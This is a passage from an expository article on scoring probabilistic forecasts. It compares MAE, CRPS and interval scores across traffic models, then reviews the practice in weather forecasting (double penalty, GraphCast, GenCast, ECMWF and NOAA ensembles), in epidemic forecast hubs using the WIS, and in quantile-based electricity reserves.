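Twelve of these comparisons give MAE, CRPS and an interval score for short-term forecasts or, in the survey, for a single period. Their rank correlations with MAE are:

| Study | Dataset | Models | CRPS | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Besher and colleagues | Bay Area occupancy | 13 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| | Belgian COVID-19 | 16 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| RIPCN | PEMS03 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
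| | PEMS04 | 10 | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| | PEMS08 | 10 | 0.49 | 0.14 |
| | Seattle | 10 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| CoST | Bike trips, Washington | 7 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| | Taxi trips, Beijing | 7 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| | Mobile traffic, Shanghai | 7 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| | Mobile traffic, Nanjing | 7 | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| | Crowds, Beijing | 6 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| | Crowds, Baltimore | 6 | 0.43 | 0.49 |

The average correlation is 0.73 for CRPS and 0.62 for the interval score, and it is lower for the interval score in ten of the twelve rows. Each row's correlations depend on only a few models. Without SDER, for example, the 0.14 for PEMS08 would be 0.42. The rows are also not independent, because the same models appear in several of them.

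CRPS follows MAE closely in about half of the rows. In the RIPCN comparison it often doesn't, even though the paper approximates CRPS from quantiles between 5% and 95%, which leaves out the far tails. Much of the disagreement there comes from DER and SDER, whose predicted distributions are poor in the middle as well as in the tails.

Someone choosing a model cares most about which one ranks first. The model with the lowest MAE also has the best CRPS in ten of the twelve comparisons and the best interval score in seven. But in all seven, that model is either RIPCN or CoST, and its own developers ran the tests.

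When a model comes first on everything in its own paper, the result is poor evidence that the scores agree. The developers needn't have done anything improper. They know their own model best, tune it most carefully, and are more likely to publish a comparison that it wins. They also decide which scores to report. Haochen Lv's two papers, for example, use an interval score for RIPCN and an energy score for REMIND, so readers can't compare the two models' intervals.

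The competing models in the RIPCN and CoST papers allow a fairer comparison, since most of them come from other teams. The exceptions are NPDiff in the CoST tables and DiffSTG in the RIPCN tables, since two of DiffSTG's authors also worked on RIPCN. Leaving RIPCN and CoST out of their own tables gives ten comparisons. The model with the lowest MAE has the best CRPS in only three of them, and the best interval score in one, the Beijing taxi data. In the Shanghai mobile-traffic data, the top two models have nearly equal CRPS (0.200 and 0.201), so the count of three may be slightly too low.

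Some of these competitors are also unusual choices for forecasting. CSDI and PriSTI, for instance, are methods for filling gaps in data, which may explain their weak point forecasts in the RIPCN comparison. MAE and the other scores might agree more closely across a set of models built for forecasting. The survey covered a broader set of models and found higher correlations, but it tested each model on only one time period.

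## Forecasting in use: weather, epidemics and electricity

Most of the comparisons above come from researchers who tested their own models on historical data. Weather centres, health agencies and electricity companies issue forecasts that people act on, and researchers in all three fields routinely score probabilistic forecasts as well as point forecasts.

### The double penalty

Suppose a storm will raise the wind by 20 metres per second in one of three neighbouring map cells, each equally likely. These are the expected errors of four forecasts, added up over the three cells:

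| Forecast | Squared error | Absolute error | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full storm in the middle cell | 533 | 26.7 | 26.7 |
| No storm | 400 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| A third of the storm in each cell | 267 | 26.7 | 26.7 |
| Ensemble of three maps, with the full storm in a different cell each time | 267 (mean) | 20.0 (median) | 13.3 |

The sharp forecast in the first row is wrong two times in three. When it is wrong, it is penalised once for the cell that the storm hit and again for the cell where it had placed the storm, which meteorologists call the double penalty. A forecast that leaves the storm out is penalised only once. Squared error favours the third forecast, which shows a weak wind in all three cells, although that outcome can't happen. The ensemble's mean does as well on squared error as the blurred map, even though every map in the ensemble shows a storm at full strength.

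A network trained on squared error learns to blur for the same reason. Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, consider an outcome with a standard deviation of 1 and a forecast with standard deviation σ, whose correlation with the outcome is ρ. The expected squared error is

$$\sigma^2 + 1 - 2\sigma\rho,$$

which is lowest when σ equals ρ. If ρ is 0.6, the best forecast has only 60% of the real variability and a squared error of 0.64. A forecast with the same information and realistic variability has a squared error of 0.80, so its RMSE is 12% higher.

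The same calculation applies separately to features of each size. Pressure systems thousands of kilometres wide are predictable for days, so they keep nearly their full strength. Thunderstorms aren't, so they fade from the map as the horizon grows. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) gives the squared error of a wave-shaped feature of amplitude *A*, with ℓ waves around the globe, when the forecast is off by an angle Δθ:

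$$A^2\left[1-\cos(\ell\,\Delta\theta)\right].$$

Omitting a wave of amplitude *A* from the forecast gives a mean squared error of *A*²/2. Including the wave gives a larger error if the forecast misplaces it by more than a sixth of a wavelength, which is about 1,300 km for a wave 8,000 km long but only 33 km for one of 200 km.

Timing errors in traffic forecasts can incur a double penalty. If a jam cuts speeds from 60 to 20 mph for half an hour, a forecast that places the same jam 20 minutes too late is wrong by 40 mph at eight five-minute steps, four between the real and predicted starts and four between the real and predicted ends. A forecast of no jam is wrong by 40 mph at only six steps, so it has a lower MAE and RMSE, although a traffic controller would much rather have the late forecast.

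### GraphCast and its blurred maps

Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2022) trained GraphCast, a graph neural network, on 39 years of weather data to minimise squared error. It makes point forecasts up to ten days ahead at about a million grid points. GraphCast had a lower RMSE than HRES, the high-resolution physics-based forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), on 90.3% of 1,380 targets, each a combination of variable, altitude and horizon.

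HRES simulates physical equations, so its forecasts don't blur, which might have put it at a disadvantage in the comparison. Lam and colleagues therefore fitted the best possible blurring filter to both sets of forecasts. GraphCast still outperformed HRES on 88.0% of targets, so blurring explains very little of its lead.

But the blur matters when forecasting storms. Subich and colleagues found that GraphCast's five-day forecasts had lost a quarter of the energy in features about 1,250 km across, with larger losses at smaller scales. GraphCast's five-day forecast of Hurricane Ian in 2022 placed the storm within about 125 km of its actual position but made it far too weak.

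Subich and colleagues retrained GraphCast briefly with a loss that penalizes errors in the strength and position of features separately, so weakening an uncertain storm no longer lowers the loss. They report that the effective resolution improved from 1,250 km to 160 km, but the two figures use different criteria. The first is the scale at which the maps lose detail, and the second is the scale at which they start to contain too much. Still, the retrained model's hurricanes were about as strong as those in the HRES data, and its errors in hurricane position were no larger than before.

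In the same experiment, Subich and colleagues built simple ensembles from nine forecasts of the same moment, each started at a different time. The new loss improved the CRPS of these ensembles but hardly changed the RMSE of their mean.

### From one forecast to fifty

ECMWF has long run ENS, an ensemble of 50 forecasts that start from slightly different estimates of the current weather. *WeatherBench 2* (Rasp, Hoyer and colleagues, 2023) is a public benchmark built around the practices of weather centres like ECMWF. Its headline scores are RMSE and CRPS for seven variables, including temperature, wind speed and pressure. The code also accepts point forecasts, so a model that produces only those can appear in both the RMSE and CRPS tables.

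Rainfall is the exception. Most places are dry on most days, so RMSE strongly favours smooth maps with a little rain everywhere. WeatherBench 2 instead pairs the CRPS with a score based on whether the forecast has the right category (dry, light or heavy). HRES did best on that score and blurrier forecasts, such as the mean of ENS, did worse, but the order was reversed on RMSE.

Blurring also distorts quantities that users calculate from a forecast, such as wind speed. If a wind of 10 metres per second is equally likely to blow from the east or the west, the average is zero wind. Rasp and colleagues found that GraphCast's wind speeds were too low, and more so at longer horizons, although Lam and colleagues had found no such bias in the east-west and north-south wind components.

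Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2023) trained GenCast, a diffusion model that generates possible weather states instead of an average one. They compared 50 GenCast forecasts with the 50 members of ENS over 2019. GenCast had a significantly better CRPS on 97.4% of 1,320 targets. The RMSE of its ensemble mean was as good or better on 96% and significantly better on 82%.

An ensemble made from GraphCast by perturbing its starting conditions beat ENS on CRPS for only 27% of targets, mostly at short horizons. GraphCast itself beat HRES on 90% of targets, but ENS is a harder baseline. Rasp and colleagues found that GraphCast and similar models had a lower RMSE than the ENS mean only for the first three to six days. The GraphCast ensemble was also consistently overconfident. GraphCast's large lead in point accuracy over HRES, a single forecast, was therefore a poor guide to its performance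 as an ensemble.

Other groups train directly on the CRPS. Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024), in *AIFS-CRPS*, did this at ECMWF, and Alet, Price and colleagues (2025), in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, did it at Google DeepMind with a model called FGN. FGN makes only two forecasts, *x*₁ and *x*₂, for each training example, and its loss at each grid point is

$$\tfrac12\left(|x_1-y|+|x_2-y|\right)-\tfrac12\,|x_1-x_2|.$$

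The loss for a pair of forecasts is zero if the outcome *y* lies between them, and otherwise it is the distance from *y* to the nearer one. Forecasts that are far apart often straddle the outcome, but they can miss by a lot when both fall on the same side. On average, the loss is lowest when the spread of the forecasts matches the spread of possible outcomes.

If one of the two forecasts matches the outcome exactly, the other can take any value without penalty. Lang and colleagues were concerned that this could disrupt training at low numerical precision, so they mixed in a small share of the ordinary CRPS, which penalizes the other forecast's error.

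| Model | Members | Baseline | Better CRPS | Better RMSE of the ensemble mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenCast | 50 | ENS, 2019 | 97.4% of targets | 96% (including ties) |
| AIFS-CRPS | 50 | ENS, 2024 | most upper-air variables | most upper-air variables |
| FGN | 56 | GenCast, 2023 | 99.9% of targets | 100% |

AIFS-CRPS improved on ENS by 5% to 20% for most upper-air variables, but did worse at very high altitudes and on rainfall towards the end of the 15-day forecast. FGN improved on GenCast by an average of 6.5% on CRPS and 5.8% on RMSE. The percentages in the table can't be used to rank the three models, because the baselines and test years differ.

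In these comparisons, the model with the best CRPS mostly has the best RMSE too. The developers didn't have to give up point accuracy to score the whole distribution, since the mean of a good ensemble is a good point forecast. But the training loss alone doesn't explain FGN's lead, because FGN combines four networks of about 180 million parameters each, while GenCast has 57 million in total. Alet and colleagues also tested a single, smaller network without the later training stages, and it still beat GenCast on almost everything.

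FGN is trained with a loss computed separately at each location, yet its CRPS for regional averages was 8.7% better than GenCast's. Alet and colleagues think this is because all the randomness in a map of 87 million values comes from just 32 random numbers, which affect the whole globe together. A traffic model that drew a few random numbers for the whole city might improve in the same way, although roads don't share the physics that links neighbouring weather.

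Price and colleagues also estimated what a forecast is worth to someone who can pay to prepare for extreme heat. They should prepare whenever the probability of the event exceeds the cost of preparing divided by the loss it would prevent. A point forecast gives no probability to compare with this ratio. For a ratio of 1 to 20 and a temperature that occurs about once in seven years, GenCast's day-ahead forecasts were worth 1.9 times as much as ENS's, with both measured relative to relying on long-run averages.

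### What weather centres run in late 2026

ECMWF began running AIFS ENS, the operational form of AIFS-CRPS, alongside its physics-based ensemble on 1 July 2025 (ECMWF, 2025). Four months earlier, it had introduced AIFS Single, which makes a single forecast. According to ECMWF's *Machine Learning Process for AIFS ENS*, AIFS ENS members don't show the smoothing seen in AIFS Single.

ECMWF's *AIFS ENS v2* describes the current version, dated 12 May 2026, which produces 51 forecasts four times a day, each covering 15 days on a grid of about 31 km. Its training uses a new loss that applies a proper score at several spatial scales, instead of the CRPS at each point alone. ECMWF still produces point forecasts with AIFS Single, which it upgraded on the same day. It has stopped its experimental runs of outside models such as GraphCast.

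ECMWF's *AIFS-SUBS* (2026), published on 4 December, extends the approach to forecasts up to six weeks ahead with an experimental ensemble. From the second week to the sixth, it matches the probabilistic skill of the physics-based ensemble.

The US weather agency, NOAA, put three AI-based systems into operation in December 2025, according to insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025). One makes single forecasts. The second, AIGEFS, is a 31-member ensemble, and the third, HGEFS, combines those members with the 31 members of NOAA's physics-based ensemble, GEFS. NOAA's *NCEP AIGEFS/HGEFS Operational Verification* lists four runs a day for both AIGEFS and HGEFS.

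AIGEFS is based on GraphCast. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2025) explain in *The AIGFS, AIGEFS, and Hybrid GEFS (HGEFS) Applications* that its spread comes from different starting conditions and different versions of the network saved during training. They judged AIGEFS comparable to GEFS, while NOAA now credits it with about an extra day of skill on its verification page. HGEFS beat both ensembles on CRPS and ensemble-mean RMSE.

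HGEFS nevertheless forecasts hurricane intensity less well than GEFS does. This may be another effect of the double penalty, since half its members come from a network designed to minimise squared error. A model can therefore have good average scores, both deterministic and probabilistic, and still be weak at forecasting the events that people most want to prepare for. Rasp and colleagues warn that neither RMSE nor CRPS focuses on extremes.

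### Epidemics: one file format for dozens of teams

In April 2020, Nicholas Reich's group at the University of Massachusetts Amherst set up the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub in partnership with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Teams sent in weekly forecasts of deaths and cases, and later of hospital admissions, and the Hub combined them into an ensemble.

Earlier influenza challenges had asked forecasters for the probability that the outcome would fall in each of several fixed ranges. This was practical for the percentage of doctor's visits due to flu, which stays within familiar limits. Weekly COVID-19 deaths could be a handful in Vermont and more than 20,000 nationwide, and nobody knew how high they would go. Quantiles work at any scale, so the Hub asked for 23 of them for each forecast of deaths. The log score used in the flu challenges needs a full distribution rather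 than just a set of quantiles, so the evaluators used the WIS instead.

The main evaluation, *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality in the United States* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022), covers 27 models over the first year and a half of the pandemic. Only about two-thirds of the models beat a simple baseline that took last week's deaths as its median and based its spread on past weekly changes. The combined ensemble was more consistently accurate than the individual models.

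Teams often skipped weeks or states, so a plain average of the WIS would have favoured anyone who missed the hardest ones. Cramer and colleagues compared each pair of models only on the forecasts that both had made. For model *i*, they took the geometric mean of its WIS ratios against all *M* models,

$$\theta_i = \left(\prod_{j=1}^{M}\frac{\text{WIS}_i}{\text{WIS}_j}\right)^{1/M},$$

and divided it by the same figure for the baseline. A result of 0.8 means a score about 20% better than the baseline's. City forecasters could use the same method for networks whose detectors fail at different times.

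Calibration failures were worst in forecasts of cases. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) evaluated forecasts from 24 teams between August 2020 and December 2021. Most beat the baseline on average. But coverage of the 95% intervals fell below 50% as cases rose in the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves, when hospitals most needed a warning. MAE would have shown large errors in those weeks, but not that the teams had assigned them little probability.

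Since then, the CDC's influenza forecasting programme, FluSight, has also adopted quantiles and the WIS. Mathis, Webber and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons*, found that six of 23 models beat the baseline in the first season and 12 of 18 in the second. The combined ensemble ranked second in the first season and fifth in the second. Even skilled teams can fail to beat a simple baseline, and this was visible only because all of them were compared with the same one.

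A shared score also gives automated research a target. Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues (2025), in *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*, had a language model write and revise forecasting programs, keeping those that scored well. For COVID-19 hospital admissions in the 2024–25 season, 14 of the resulting models had a better WIS than the Hub's ensemble. The models made these forecasts after the fact, whereas the Hub's teams had to forecast in real time, from recent counts that hospitals might still revise.

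### Counts, growth rates and hospital beds

Large states and the peaks of epidemic waves contribute most to an average weighted interval score (WIS). Bracher and colleagues defended this weighting, but Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023) argue in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales* for taking logarithms of the forecasts and outcomes before scoring.

The case for scoring epidemic forecasts on the log scale rests on how epidemics grow. Suppose a state has 1,000 cases this week and a model predicts 1,000 for next week, but cases double to 2,000. Some weeks later, the state has 4,000 cases and the model predicts 8,000, but the wave has peaked and the count stays at 4,000. Both times, the model got the growth rate wrong by a factor of two. On the natural scale, the error is 1,000 cases at the start of the wave and 4,000 at the peak. On the log scale, both errors are 0.69.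 The log scale therefore gives more weight to missing the start of a wave, relative to missing the peak, and missing the start usually loses a health agency the most time.

Bosse and colleagues applied the transformation log(*x* + 1) to forecasts from the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub and found that it changed the ranking of the models. Teams did not have to submit new forecasts, because transforming a submitted quantile gives the corresponding quantile of the transformed forecast.

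The log scale can give too much weight to small errors in small places. With this transformation, predicting zero cases when three occur is as bad as predicting 1,000 when about 4,000 occur. Three cases in a small province may be chance, while 3,000 unexpected patients would overwhelm a hospital system. Reporting both scales seems sensible, because the natural scale suits someone planning beds and the log scale suits someone watching for a turn in the epidemic.

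Gerding, Reich and colleagues (2023) go a step further in *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts with allocation scoring rules*. They assume that an agency must divide *K* scarce units, such as ventilators or beds, among several regions before it knows how many each will need. If region *i* receives *xᵢ* units and needs *yᵢ*, the unmet need is

$$\sum_i \max(0,\; y_i - x_i).$$

Moving a bed from one region to another reduces the expected unmet need if the second region is more likely to run out. The agency should therefore move beds until the forecast probability of a shortage is the same everywhere, which means setting each region's number of beds at the same quantile of its demand forecast. The score is the resulting unmet need minus the shortage that would have remained even with perfect foresight.

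An agency might have 250 beds to divide between two regions that each expect to need 100, with standard deviations of 10 in the first and 40 in the second. If need is normally distributed, giving the first region 110 beds and the second 140 minimizes the expected unmet need, at 4.2 beds. With only the point forecasts, the agency would see no difference between the regions and give each 125, which raises the expected unmet need to 6.5 beds.

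For COVID-19 hospitalisations in US states, Gerding and colleagues found that the allocation score could rank models quite differently from the WIS. The example suggests one reason. Doubling both standard deviations, to 20 and 80, would leave the best division at 110 and 140, so the allocation score would not change, but the WIS would get worse. Allocation depends on which regions are more uncertain than others, and much less on whether the overall level of uncertainty is right. An agency that also has to decide how many beds to buy would need both the relative and the overall uncertainty to be right.

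The same idea fits city services such as tow trucks or shared bikes. It requires knowing how many trucks or bikes there are and what a shortage costs, which a public benchmark can't provide.

### Electricity: 99 quantiles and the size of the reserve

The Global Energy Forecasting Competition switched from scoring point forecasts in 2012 to scoring quantile forecasts in 2014. *Probabilistic energy forecasting* (Hong, Pinson and colleagues, 2016) describes the 2014 competition, in which teams submitted 99 quantiles, from the 1% to the 99% level, and were ranked by their average pinball loss. The 2014 competition had separate tracks for electricity demand, prices, wind power and solar power, and attracted 581 participants from 61 countries.

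The organisers released the data in stages, so teams had to submit forecasts for a period before seeing its outcomes. This made it harder to tune a model to the test data, which remains a risk with METR-LA because its test set has been public for years.

Grid operators can use quantiles to decide how much power plant capacity to hold in reserve in case demand is higher than forecast or the wind drops. Suppose the forecast error has a standard deviation of 200 MW in calm hours and 600 MW in unsettled ones, which are equally common. An operator who wants a 2.5% risk of running short in every hour needs reserves of about 390 MW in calm hours and 1,180 MW in unsettled ones, an average of 780 MW. An operator who can't tell the hours apart needs about 990 MW all the time for the same overall risk, which is 26% more on average and still leaves a 5% risk in the unsettled hours.

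Some grid operators now work this way. California's has used quantile regression since 2023 to set its requirements for flexible capacity, so that they depend on current forecasts of demand, wind and solar power. The financial savings from such methods are hard to measure, because an operator can't run the same day twice with different reserves. Researchers therefore rely on simulations, such as the solar-plant test by Marcotte and colleagues. Simulated savings depend on the assumed prices and penalties, so they may not carry over to another grid.

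### What traffic and city forecasters could copy

Each of the three fields has a common format for forecasts. The epidemic hubs and the 2014 competition fixed the quantile levels in advance, and weather centres share their ensembles. ECMWF's *TIGGE at 20* (2026) marks two decades of an archive that lets researchers compare ensembles from different centres. Price and colleagues took their ENS forecasts from this archive, and tested GenCast only on the variables and altitudes for which the archive holds all 50 members. An archive of traffic forecasts as quantiles would let researchers apply a new score later without retraining the models.

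Each field also has a baseline that new models must beat. In weather, the baseline is ENS, one of the best forecasting systems in the world. In epidemics, it is last week's count with a spread around it. The distribution of past speeds suggested above for METR-LA could be the baseline for traffic.

The hardest feature of these fields to copy is a user who is harmed by forecast errors. A grid operator that runs short must buy expensive power at the last minute, and a hospital that underestimates an epidemic wave runs out of beds. The traffic benchmark METR-LA has no such user, but bad forecasts do harm road agencies and bike-share companies, so a benchmark built with one of them could score the decisions that matter to it.

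Successful fields share these features, but that doesn't prove that probabilistic scores improved their forecasts. Weather centres introduced ensembles in the 1990s because small errors in the starting conditions grow quickly, and their forecasts have since also gained from faster computers and better observations. The evidence is stronger for training losses, because researchers can hold more of the other factors constant. ECMWF's two AI models have largely the same architecture, but the one trained on squared error loses fine detail as the forecast horizon grows, while the ensemble members of the one trained on the CRPS keep it.
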